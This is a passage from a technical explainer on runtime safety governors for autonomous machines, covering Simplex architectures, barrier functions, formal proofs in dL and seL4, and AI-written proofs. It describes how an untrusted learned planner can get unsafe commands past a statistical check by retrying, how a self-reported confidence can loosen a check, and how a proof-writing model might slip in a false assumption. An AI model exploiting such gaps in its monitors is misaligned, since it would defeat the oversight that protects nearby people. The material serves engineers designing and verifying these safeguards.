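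For the cart, write w for the requested acceleration and let α(h) equal h per second, so that the spare distance may shrink each second by at most its current length. The inequality becomes

−v(1 + w/b) + h ≥ 0

At 2 m/s, with b = 2 m/s² and no delay in the brake, it gives these limits:

| Gap to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +1 m/s², the most the motor can do |
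| 3 m | 2 m | 0, so the cart may hold its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s², half braking |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s², full braking |

If the planner requests +1 at a gap of three metres, the governor sends the motor zero, the permitted value closest to the request. When the command also includes steering, the governor solves a small optimisation problem at each decision to find the permitted command with the smallest squared difference from the request. Hobbs and colleagues call this family of methods active set invariance filtering.

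The designer must choose an h whose rate of change depends on the acceleration command. The plain gap, h = g, fails because it shrinks at the cart's current speed, and acceleration does not appear in that rate, so the inequality would not limit the command. Including the stopping distance in h makes its rate depend on acceleration. The designer must also show that, everywhere in the safe set, the motor and brake can carry out some command that satisfies the inequality. In the last row of the table, full braking barely satisfies it.

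A barrier function makes interventions smoother than a switch and avoids rapid alternation between driving and braking. But the governor has to do more computation, and the designer has to find a suitable h, which is the hard part for a machine with many joints. With a gentler α, the governor starts correcting the planner earlier, while with a steeper one it intervenes late and abruptly. The guarantee still depends on b, so it also fails on the dusty floor.

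The same mathematics can also determine when a Simplex system switches controllers. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching rule automatically from a barrier formula that proves the fallback controller safe. The method works even with an approximate model of the machine, provided that engineers can bound the model's error. In tests on simulated microgrids (small local electricity networks) with neural networks as main controllers, the system stayed safe even when the neural networks were deliberately attacked. When a main controller was unsafe, the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so it lost little operating time to early switching.

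### Checking a plan that ends safely

In the original Simplex design, engineers must prove the fallback controller safe before the machine runs. This proof is easy for a brake but hard for a program that steers a dozen robots past one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by having the governor check a complete plan at every decision.

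The main controller proposes one command. A second program, which may also be unreliable, extends it into a sequence that is supposed to end safely. For the cart, the sequence might be "drive on for one cycle, then brake and stay stopped". The governor simulates the sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever, the governor replaces its stored plan with the new sequence and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the simulation takes too long, the governor discards the sequence and carries out the next command of the stored plan, which passed an earlier check.

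Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either program produces, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the check never accepts an unsafe one. A governor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this result, so they prove a second one, which they call transparency. If the main controller's commands always leave a safe plan available, the second program always finds it, and the governor always recognises it as safe, then all of the main controller's commands go through unchanged.

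Their first simulation placed robots around a circle and sent each to the opposite side, so their paths all crossed in the middle. To make both planning programs unreliable, they limited how long the programs could search for good solutions. In a run with seven robots, the second program produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan brought the robots out safely. In a run with twelve, the governor rejected plans ten times, but all the robots still reached their targets. No two came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7.

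The check in this simulation was weaker than the theorem requires. It tested the distances between robots during the plan, and then whether their straight-line paths after the plan would cross. Two robots approaching each other in parallel lanes half a unit apart would never cross paths, but they would come much closer than the limit of 1.7. The simulated robots stayed far enough apart despite the weaker check. A safer test is whether each pair is already moving apart when the plan ends, because two objects moving apart at constant velocity will keep doing so.

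Mehmood and colleagues used such a test in their second simulation, in which F-16s converged on a point at 807 feet per second. The second program consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers have analysed ACAS Xu mostly for encounters between two aircraft, but in this simulation each aircraft ran a copy against every other aircraft. The governor required a horizontal separation of 1,500 feet, and anything below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

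| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, with the plan-checking governor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft far off their routes. The governor interfered less because it let them pass much closer to each other. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

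These results are for simulated aircraft that behave exactly as the governor's model predicts. Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft chose a new course every two seconds. A slow check would leave the aircraft safe on their stored plan, but the main controller would rarely be in charge. More processors or a simpler machine would help. Mehmood and colleagues' check of every position the seven robots might reach, given sensor errors or disturbances, took about two milliseconds.

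### Planners that try again

A planner built on a neural network seldom stops after one refusal. It may generate fifty routes and submit them in turn until the governor accepts one. This does no harm if the governor's check is exact, but if the check is a statistical test that sometimes errs, each additional attempt makes it more likely that the governor will accept an unsafe route.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint still marked as a draft, calculate the effect. Suppose the test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 percent of the time, every command on offer is unsafe, and the errors in different tests are independent. After k tries, the probability that at least one unsafe command has passed is

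1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The planner only has to keep proposing different commands and use the first one accepted, which requires no intent to deceive.

These figures depend on whether the tests' errors are independent. If all the tests share the same error, perhaps because they all rely on one bad scanner reading, fifty tries are no more dangerous than one. If the errors never coincide, the probability of at least one error reaches 0.50 after ten tries and certainty after twenty. A designer who knows only that each test errs 5 percent of the time cannot tell which case applies.

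To fix this, the governor in the preprint certifies the whole permitted set at once. Before considering any request, it works out every command it would accept, such as "any acceleration from −2 to 0 m/s²", and limits the chance that this set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues prove that this chance equals the probability of an unsafe command getting through under the worst possible planner, including one that knows the machine's true state. Such a planner will pick an unsafe command if the set contains one, but otherwise it cannot get one accepted, however often it retries. A command counts as unsafe here if the governor could not guarantee a safe fallback afterwards, so some unsafe commands would do no harm in practice.

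The cart's stopping formula already works this way, because at any moment it permits either every acceleration up to 1 m/s² or none. But a cart can also retry by waiting. If it stands just inside the required gap, a new and slightly different scanner reading arrives every tenth of a second, and sooner or later one will overstate the distance. For this reason, Wan and colleagues bound the risk over the whole run:

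probability of a violation ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the governor's estimated range. Each ε_t is the chance of an error in calculating the permitted set at decision t. η is the remaining risk in the design itself, such as the risk that a brake is weaker than the engineers assumed. If the governor calculates the set by a fixed formula that holds for every state in the estimated range, every ε_t is zero.

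Bounding the risk for the whole run also avoids adding up a separate sensing risk for each decision. At ten decisions a second, the cart makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep the sum below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, each decision would need a failure chance below about 3 × 10⁻¹². The range must also cover all the measurements together. If the governor relies on thirteen independent measurements, each with a 95 percent chance of lying within its own range, there is only a 51 percent chance that all thirteen do.

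The result holds only if the planner has no other route to the motor and nothing it reports can loosen the check. Wan and colleagues give the example of a governor that skips certification when the planner reports high confidence. Such a governor would never check a planner that always reported high confidence.

### Situations the sensors cannot tell apart

Certifying the set protects against unsafe commands from the planner but does not improve the scanner. The preprint's second theorem sets a limit on what any governor can do when two situations produce similar readings but call for different decisions.

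Suppose a sheet of plastic wrap hangs across the aisle. In situation x there is nothing behind it, and driving on is safe. In situation x′ a worker is standing behind it, and driving on is not. Three numbers describe how the governor performs:

- ᾱ is the most often that its permitted set may contain an unsafe command when the worker is there.
- β is the most often that it may refuse to let the cart drive on when nobody is there.
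- δ is how well the readings separate the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event in the data, so it is 0 if the readings are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Wan and colleagues prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof compares two cases. The governor permits driving on with probability at least 1 − β when nobody is there, and may do so with probability at most ᾱ when the worker is there. Its decision depends only on the data, so these probabilities can differ by no more than δ. Therefore 1 − β − ᾱ ≤ δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

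If the readings separate the two cases only weakly, with δ = 0.2, and the designer wants ᾱ to be 0.001, then β must be at least 0.799. The cart will stop for about four in five harmless sheets of plastic. To reduce that to one in twenty without putting the worker at more risk, the designer needs sensors with δ of at least 0.949. A better algorithm or a larger neural network cannot overcome this limit using the same data. More readings help only if they carry information about what is behind the sheet, so repeated laser scans don't help if the laser cannot penetrate the plastic.

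The theorem still allows safe operation. The warehouse could ban hanging plastic, so that situation x′ never arises. The cart could creep forward at a speed that is safe whether or not somebody is there, or hand over to the fallback controller and stop. But it cannot be both safe and useful by relying on the readings to tell which situation it is in. Researchers in supervisory control already knew the extreme case, in which the readings are identical, and Wan and colleagues don't claim it as new. They add the trade-off for less extreme cases. They report no experiments, so an engineer would still have to estimate δ for a real scanner and aisle, which may be harder than proving the theorem.

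### What the scanner is sure to detect

The stopping formula assumes that the governor knows the gap to the nearest person. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by several of the researchers behind *Synergistic Simplex*, gives conditions under which this assumption holds for a car. A learned system does the driving. Alongside it, a governor runs a conventional program that groups the distance readings from a laser scanner into objects, without a neural network. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, summarise the central result. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

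y ≥ kx + b

Here k and b depend on the scanner and the program, and b is unrelated to braking. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain. The program may still detect an obstacle below the line, but detection isn't guaranteed.

Under this bound, the shortest obstacle that the designer decides to protect sets the speed limit for the whole route. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.1 and b is 0.15 metres for the cart's scanner. The program is then certain to detect a standing worker 1.7 metres tall from 15.5 metres away, but a worker lying on the floor, 0.3 metres high, only from 1.5 metres. At 2 m/s the cart needs 1.97 metres to stop for someone who is not moving, so the governor has to hold it to about 1.66 m/s wherever somebody might be lying in its path.

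The scanner's rate also affects the limit. In the Synergistic Simplex simulations, the laser measured distances only twice a second. If the cart's governor received new distances every half second instead of every tenth, T would rise to 0.7 seconds and the required gap for the approaching walker at 2 m/s would grow from 4.29 to 6.75 metres.

### When a governor may use learned outputs

Perception Simplex guarantees only that the car stops for an obstacle its learned system has missed. The governor has no information about lanes, so it may also brake hard for a parked vehicle that the car would have passed. The learned system usually detects the lanes, but safety standards prohibit the governor from using that output because nobody can verify it. Bansal and colleagues ask when the prohibition can be relaxed.

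The governor guards the learned obstacle detector. To decide which other learned functions' outputs it may use, they draw the driving software as a graph, with a point for each function and an arrow for each dependency. The governor may use another learned function's output only if no chain of arrows connects that function with the detector in either direction. They treat lane detection as independent in this sense because neither detector uses the other's output.

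The governor may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a program that prepares the sensor data. One fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and give the governor wrong information at the same time, which is called a common-cause failure. For now, the governor also may not use functions that depend on the detector, because feeding their output back to the governor would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

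When the governor has lane positions, it brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. It releases the accelerator for obstacles in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds, so the car avoids the collision if obstacle detection is the only thing that fails.

The risk is higher if lane detection fails at the same time. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault alone leads to an accident, f₂ the chance that an unguarded missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault also corrupts the governor. When both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is f₁ under Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under the new design. This increase can be large, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the chance rises from 0.20 to 0.56. With the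 learned system alone, it would be 0.92.

They defend the change by arguing that every design already has to assume that lane detection works, just as it assumes that the brakes work, because a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. The formal guarantee never covered lane faults, so the argument is fair in that respect. But Perception Simplex would brake for an obstacle straight ahead even if the software placed it in the wrong lane, and the new governor might not.

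Bansal and colleagues measured the benefit in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a learned driving system called TransFuser++. They recorded the system's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate a detector missing the obstacle completely. They ran each of three designs ten times in each of two situations.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
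|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Governor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The car never hit the obstacle in the next lane, so the third column shows how often a governor stopped it unnecessarily. Lane information reduced these stops from nine runs in ten to three. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to estimate how large the improvement would be on other roads. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both governors prevented every collision, but no run completed the route because each ended at the emergency stop.

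The governor also sends information back to the learned system. When it rejects a command, it reports which limits the command broke and allows one more attempt before braking. Wan and colleagues worry about such retries, and this one is harmless only because Bansal and colleagues assume the check never accepts an unsafe command. If the check had an independent 5 percent chance of error on each attempt, the second attempt would nearly double the risk, to 9.75 percent. TransFuser++ cannot accept such limits, so Bansal and colleagues tested the feedback with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. No simulated car has combined this feedback with the link in the other direction.

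The guarantee assumes that every sensor works and that every obstacle is either stationary or moving away, so it suits a motorway with separated traffic better than a warehouse full of people on foot. The experiments also assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they measured how much a governor gains from a correct learned output but did not test the effect of a wrong one.

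## How a safety kernel is proved correct

The stopping check protects a worker only if it uses an accurate model of how the cart moves and the governor's program carries it out correctly. Engineers can prove much of this. They turn the requirement into a formula, describe the cart's motion in equations, and prove that the braking rule keeps the formula true. They then prove that the source code follows the rule and check that the machine code matches the source.

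### The requirement as a formula

In words, the requirement is that the cart must not drive into anyone. If g is the gap to the nearest person, a first attempt at a specification is that g > 0 at all times. No governor can ensure that, because a worker may walk up to a parked cart and lean on it. A better version uses the cart's speed, v:

g > 0 ∨ v = 0

This means the gap is positive or the cart is standing still. The original sentence did not specify what should hold for a parked cart, and the designers have to decide this to write the formula.

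*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that formal proof can never fully settle whether the formula captures what people wanted, because their idea of the right system is not itself a formal object. Engineers can still check the formula by having colleagues review it or by proving that it has the consequences they expect.

### Proving the braking rule

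The next proof has to cover a program that makes decisions in steps and a cart that moves continuously between them. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, describes both in one notation. Its main elements are:

- w := ∗ gives w any value at all.
- ?F lets a run continue only if F is true.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α∗ repeats α any number of times.
- {x′ = f & F} lets time pass while x changes at the rate f, for as long as F stays true.

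The governor's decision and the cart's motion then take two lines, in which w is the acceleration:

ctrl: (?(g ≥ d); w := ∗; ?(−b ≤ w ≤ a)) ∪ w := −b

motion: t := 0; {g′ = −v, v′ = w, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

Here d is the gap that the stopping formula requires, assuming the person stands still and the brake acts at once. If the gap is large enough, the planner may choose any acceleration from −b to a. Braking is always allowed. The cart then moves for at most T seconds before the next decision. Because w := ∗ allows any value, the proof covers every possible planner, including one not yet trained.

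The claim to prove is

g ≥ v²/(2b) ∧ v ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; motion)∗](g > 0 ∨ v = 0)

The square brackets mean "after every run of", so the formula means that if the cart starts with enough room to stop, it meets the specification however long it operates.

The proof uses the condition g ≥ v²/(2b) as an invariant and has three parts. First, the invariant holds at the start by assumption. Second, it implies the specification, because when the gap is zero the speed must be zero too. Third, one decision followed by one stretch of motion preserves it. While the cart brakes for t seconds, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by vt − bt²/2, so the inequality still holds. If the planner is in charge, the test g ≥ d leaves enough room for the worst the planner can do before the next decision.

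KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks such arguments mechanically. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reports that KeYmaera X usually completes proofs about models of this size automatically once a person supplies the invariant. The proof holds for any suitable values of a, b and T, so a change of brake pads requires a new number but no new proof.

### NASA's framework

The cart's proof covers one machine. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, proves a general rule that engineers can reuse for Simplex designs. The team used PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover, with an added library for reasoning in dL.

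They write the main controller as α, the fallback controller as β, the safety property as S and the condition for leaving α in charge as M. The whole system is

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))∗

The m around α means that the monitor checks M at least once every τ seconds. An engineer also chooses a handover condition, G, that describes the states from which the fallback controller can cope. PVS then guarantees that S always holds if the engineer proves three things:

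1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. After any monitored run of α from a safe state, S is true, and so is M or G.
3. From any state in G, the fallback controller keeps S true however long it runs.

Only the second proof involves the main controller, and it may need only a limit on what that controller can physically do. In the framework's automatic-braking example, the main controller is a black box that can accelerate a vehicle at no more than A, and the fallback brakes at A. The vehicle starts at rest and must stay at least a distance D from a wall at W.

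Suppose the wall is 10 metres away, D is 2 metres and A is 2 m/s², so the vehicle has 8 metres in which to accelerate and stop. From rest at full acceleration, it reaches the halfway point after 2 seconds, moving at 4 m/s, and full braking takes the remaining 4 metres. A monitor that checks continuously could therefore let the vehicle travel 4 metres before handing over. One that checks every 0.1 seconds must hand over at 3.61 metres, and one that checks every second must hand over at 1 metre. If checks may be more than 2 seconds apart, no threshold works, because the vehicle can pass the halfway point before the second check.

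Slagel and colleagues report that they found this limit on τ through the proof. A test engineer who always ran the monitor at ten checks a second might never have found it. The example is also wastefully cautious, since the vehicle must brake near halfway even when it is moving slowly.

The paper prints the threshold as (√(A(W − D)) − τ)²/2, which agrees with the figures above only when A is 1. With A = 2 and a check every tenth of a second, the formula gives a threshold of 7.6 metres. A vehicle moving at 3.9 m/s at that point needs another 3.8 metres to stop and would hit the wall. A machine-checked proof covers only the formulas entered into the prover, so an engineer who copies a formula from a printed page has to check it again.

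*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, extends the work to drones. In one example, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The monitor must check more often than once every √(2D/A) seconds, the time the drone takes to move the required distance D at sideways acceleration A. The paper also adds a rule for returning control to the main controller. The rule is used to prove that at least one run of the fallback brings the drone back to a state where the main controller may resume, which is weaker than proving that every run does.

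### Checking the cart against the model

All these proofs are about equations, so they no longer apply if the real brake is weaker than b. ModelPlex, an addition to KeYmaera X (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016, *ModelPlex*), generates checks that compare the running machine with the proved model.

The obvious check is the safety condition itself, but it comes too late. Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank that must not overflow. By the time a monitor detects that the level is above the rim, water is on the floor. ModelPlex starts instead from the question of whether any run of the model leads from the previous reading to the new one. In dL this is

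⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺)

where x is the earlier state, x⁺ is the later one and the angle brackets mean "after at least one run of". A computer cannot evaluate this quickly while the cart is moving, because it contains loops and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses the theorem prover in advance to reduce it to plain arithmetic. At runtime the governor only has to insert the latest numbers.

Bohrer and colleagues show the result for a slow robot in a corridor. Its top speed is V, its distance from the nearest obstacle is d, and it makes a decision at least every ε seconds. Apart from some bookkeeping, the check on a newly chosen speed v⁺ is

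(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

The robot may drive if it cannot reach the obstacle before its next decision, and it may always stop. This check on the controller does the same job as the cart's governor, but a prover derived it from the safety proof instead of a person writing it by hand.

A second check compares the cart's actual motion with the model's prediction. If the cart brakes fully from 2 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 1.8 m/s a tenth of a second later, but on the dusty floor, where b is really 1.5 m/s², the speed is 1.85 m/s. A good wheel sensor could detect the difference. Detecting it would not help with this stop, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can, but the governor could impose a lower speed limit afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a mismatch may appear only once the machine is already unsafe. They add a third check that assumes the model's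 error is bounded, for example that the brake delivers between 1.5 and 2 m/s², and intervenes if any error within that bound could cause a violation before the next decision. The safety guarantee requires some such bound, because no speed is safe for a cart whose brake may fail completely.

### From the rule to source code

Equations use exact numbers, but a chip rounds them, so VeriPhy, the toolchain by Bohrer and colleagues, stores each quantity as two machine numbers with the true value between them. If the cart's required gap is 1.31 metres and the measured gap lies between 1.30 and 1.32, the program cannot confirm that the gap is large enough, so it brakes. This is safe because the model always permits braking.

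VeriPhy automatically turns a proved dL model into a running program and carries the safety proof over to it. KeYmaera X proves the model safe, and ModelPlex generates the checks. Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, verifies both the program that rechecks KeYmaera X's proof and the switch to rounded numbers. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, produces the machine code. Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on ordinary robot hardware. They still had to trust some parts, including the core code of two provers (about 12,000 lines in all) and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assumed that the untrusted controller cannot write to the governor's memory. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) later applied the same tools to robots that steer through a series of waypoints in two dimensions, and proved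 that the modelled robot both stays safe and reaches its waypoints.

Programmers who write the governor in C by hand need a different proof, called refinement. It shows that the detailed program never does anything that the simpler specification does not allow. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, define it for a specification A and a program C as

for all s and as: execution C s as ⊆ execution A s as

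Here *s* is a starting state, *as* is a sequence of events, and "execution" is the set of states that can result. For the cart, *A* might be "if the gap is too small, command the brake before the cycle ends". The C program may read the scanner before or after the wheel sensor, but it must not end a cycle without commanding the brake if the gap is too small.

The most thoroughly documented refinement proof for C is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the processor and memory for every other program, so a fault in it can damage all of them. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept small by moving jobs such as running devices into ordinary programs.

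The seL4 team linked three descriptions of the kernel in Isabelle/HOL: an abstract specification, an executable specification and the C code. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, and the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into the executable specification. They then wrote the C code by hand for speed.

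Proving more than 150 invariants took about 80 percent of the team's effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. One of the simpler invariants requires that if an item in a list points forward to a second item, the second points back to the first. Code anywhere in the kernel can break such an invariant, so the team had to show that every operation preserves it.

Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had already uncovered. Many of the 144 were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared the interrupt controller's "nothing waiting" signal with the wrong value, although the rest of the kernel used the right one. These errors were simple, but Klein and colleagues note that many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

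### From source to machine code

A processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the C code. A compiler can have bugs too, and there are two ways to avoid relying on it.

The seL4 team checked the compiler's output. A tool built on the theorem prover HOL4 uses a detailed model of the ARM processor to describe mathematically what the machine code does. Automatic solvers, including Z3 and SONOLAR, then show that the machine code behaves as the C code does. The check took about two person-years to develop and found no genuine compiler faults in seL4. It covers only one program, so engineers must repeat it after each change, but this takes little work because the tool is automatic. According to the seL4 project's explanation of its proofs, the check works at moderate levels of compiler optimisation.

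Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France instead proved their C compiler, CompCert, correct once for every program it accepts. CompCert translates C through a series of intermediate languages, each a little closer to machine code. The team used the Coq theorem prover to show that each translation's output behaves like its input, then combined the proofs. For some difficult steps, such as assigning variables to the processor's registers, an unproved program can produce each result and a proved checker then examines it. The guarantee applies only to source code whose behaviour the C language defines, so it doesn't cover a governor that reads past the end of an array.

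Independent tests provide evidence that this worked. The seL4 project quotes a study that used a program called Csmith to generate random C code and look for compilers that translated it wrongly. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found no such errors in the early 2011 development version of CompCert, though they found some in every other compiler they tested.

### Sharing a chip with the planner

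A correct governor can still fail if the planner overwrites its data. Two further seL4 proofs address this. The integrity proof shows that no program can change data without permission, and the confidentiality proof shows that none can read or infer it without permission. Murray and colleagues completed the confidentiality proof in November 2012, and it applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code at the time.

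seL4 grants permissions through capabilities, which are tokens that the kernel stores and no program can forge. Each capability refers to one object, such as a page of memory, and specifies what its holder may do with that object. On the cart, designers would give the governor the only capability for the memory addresses that control the motor drive. They would give the planner a capability to write requests to a shared page, but none for the drive. The planner could then run any code, even a complete copy of Linux, without being able to send the motor a command. This satisfies two of the conditions for a safety kernel, that every command passes through it and that nothing can tamper with it.

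The guarantee depends on designers distributing the capabilities correctly. They can describe the intended distribution in a language called capDL, and in some versions of seL4, a program that has been proved correct sets up the system to match that description at startup.

The cart needs integrity much more than confidentiality, since a planner that can read the governor's stopping distance does no harm. It also needs the governor to run on time. The kernel in that proof runs partitions, which are walled-off groups of programs, in a fixed order and gives each a fixed share of processor time. But Murray and colleagues found that a partition could overrun its share by making a request to the kernel just before its time ran out. A designer therefore has to add the longest possible overrun to T in the stopping formula. A separate analysis of the machine code gives an upper limit on how long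 each kernel request can take.

Professional attackers have tested this kind of isolation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, in 2012. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers rebuilt the software of its mission computer on seL4, with older, unproved programs confined to partitions. DARPA then gave a team of attackers six weeks, the source code and full administrator rights inside the Linux partition that handled the camera. They could crash that partition, but they could not break out of it or disturb the rest of the system.

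In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by members of the seL4 team and their partners, reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not make the flight unsafe, and that the pilot did not touch the controls.

The attackers started with more access than most intruders gain, so their failure is informative. But the trials tested only whether a hostile program could escape from its partition, not whether the flight software would make good decisions when nobody was attacking it. Engineers had not proved all of that software correct.

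### Theorem proving, model checking and static analysis

"Formally verified" can describe work by several methods that establish different things.

In theorem proving, people guide a computer through a mathematical proof. The proof can cover any property they can express and an unlimited number of states, such as every possible speed and gap. Theorem proving takes the most work of the three methods, but it is the only one the seL4 team considered strong enough for a full proof that the kernel does what its specification requires.

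For the cart, a model checker could explore every reachable state and show that no sequence of button presses, crashes and restarts leaves the drive energised while the governor is off. The checker needs little human guidance, and when a property fails, it usually produces a sequence of events that leads to the failure. But the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the design, so engineers often check a simplified version, and the result applies only to that version.

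Static analysis examines code without running it, usually for a fixed list of errors such as division by zero. A sound analyser never misses an error of the type it looks for, so a clean report from one proves that the governor's code has no such errors. Many analysers are unsound and report only likely errors. Even a sound analyser would pass a braking formula with a plus where there should be a minus, because the program would calculate the wrong distance without crashing.

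Engineers can combine the methods. The seL4 team used static analysis for its timing limits and theorem proving for nearly everything else. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement explains how to claim certification credit for all three. Railway builders have long used the B method, in which they develop a program and its refinement proof together.

### What a proof costs

Klein and colleagues recorded the effort behind seL4 in unusual detail.

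| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for proofs | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 | 11.5 |
| Integrity and confidentiality proofs | 4.1 |
| Machine-code check | 2 |

The correctness proof, with its tools, took about nine times as long as developing the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, says the first version of the proof had 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of C. The security proofs took much less work because the team could prove the security properties for the short abstract specification, and refinement then showed that they also held for the code. Murray and colleagues at first estimated the confidentiality work at 51 person-months, and a later week-by-week count reduced this to about 41.

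The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues, who did the work, forecast that an equally experienced team repeating the job with the existing tools would need eight person-years, or $127 per line. A standard estimating formula gives four person-years for ordinary development of a kernel this size. By that forecast, a second proved kernel would cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

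A governor can be much smaller than a kernel. At the rate achieved for seL4's own specifications and proofs, specifying and proving 500 lines would take eight or nine months. This estimate is rough because kernel code is unusually entangled and the governor also needs a proof about motion. An ordinary safety program also needs a lot of testing, review and documentation, which further narrows the difference in effort.

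Changes to a verified kernel require more proof work. The seL4 team found that a small optimisation took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. Adding interrupts and new memory features took several months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. Some of the work can also be automated without machine learning. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe tools that generate a program and its proof together.

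### Proofs written by AI

One reason language models are well suited to writing proofs is that a bad proof does no damage, since the prover rejects it and the model can try again. If the prover is sound, repeated attempts cannot get an invalid proof accepted, whereas a planner that submits fifty routes to an unreliable statistical test may get a bad one accepted by chance.

Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well AI models could write programs and prove them correct. *Verina*, by Ye, Yan and colleagues, set 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language that is also a theorem prover. With one attempt per task, the best general-purpose model wrote correct code for 61 percent of them and adequate specifications for 51 percent, but completed the proof for under 4 percent. Later that year, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, gave models the specification and asked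 for a program with its proof. They succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 82 percent in Dafny, where an automatic solver does much of the proving. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so these scores are best read as a lower limit.

The tasks were mostly short, self-contained programs, closer to a braking check than to seL4, where one change can break invariants across the whole kernel. The results are good evidence that small governors are becoming easier to prove correct, but weak evidence about large systems.

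If AI models could write every proof, the remaining work would include writing the kernel and its specifications. For seL4, the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the specifications about half a person-year, less in total than the four person-years estimated for an ordinary kernel. People would also have to read the specifications and assumptions much more carefully, because a model that cannot prove the cart's rule for a walking person might add the assumption that everyone stands still, and the prover would accept the result.

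## What the proof leaves out

If one of the assumptions behind a proof is false, the cart can hit someone even though every step of the proof is valid. The seL4 team has published the assumptions behind its proof. Each of these assumptions matters to the cart because its governor and planner could share a processor under seL4.

### The assumptions behind seL4

The list is in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the body that maintains the kernel.

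About 340 lines of the Arm version are in assembly language, which programmers write one processor instruction at a time. These lines run when the processor enters or leaves the kernel, and the team assumes they are correct. On the cart, they save the governor's working values before the planner runs and restore them afterwards. If they restored one value wrongly, the governor could resume its calculation with one of the planner's numbers in place of the distance to the worker.

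About another 1,200 lines of code start the kernel. The proof assumes that this code has already run and left the kernel in memory and in a consistent state. If the startup code left the planner able to write to the governor's memory, the integrity proof would start from a false assumption. The team once proved an earlier version of the startup code correct down to a detailed specification, but no proof covers the current version.

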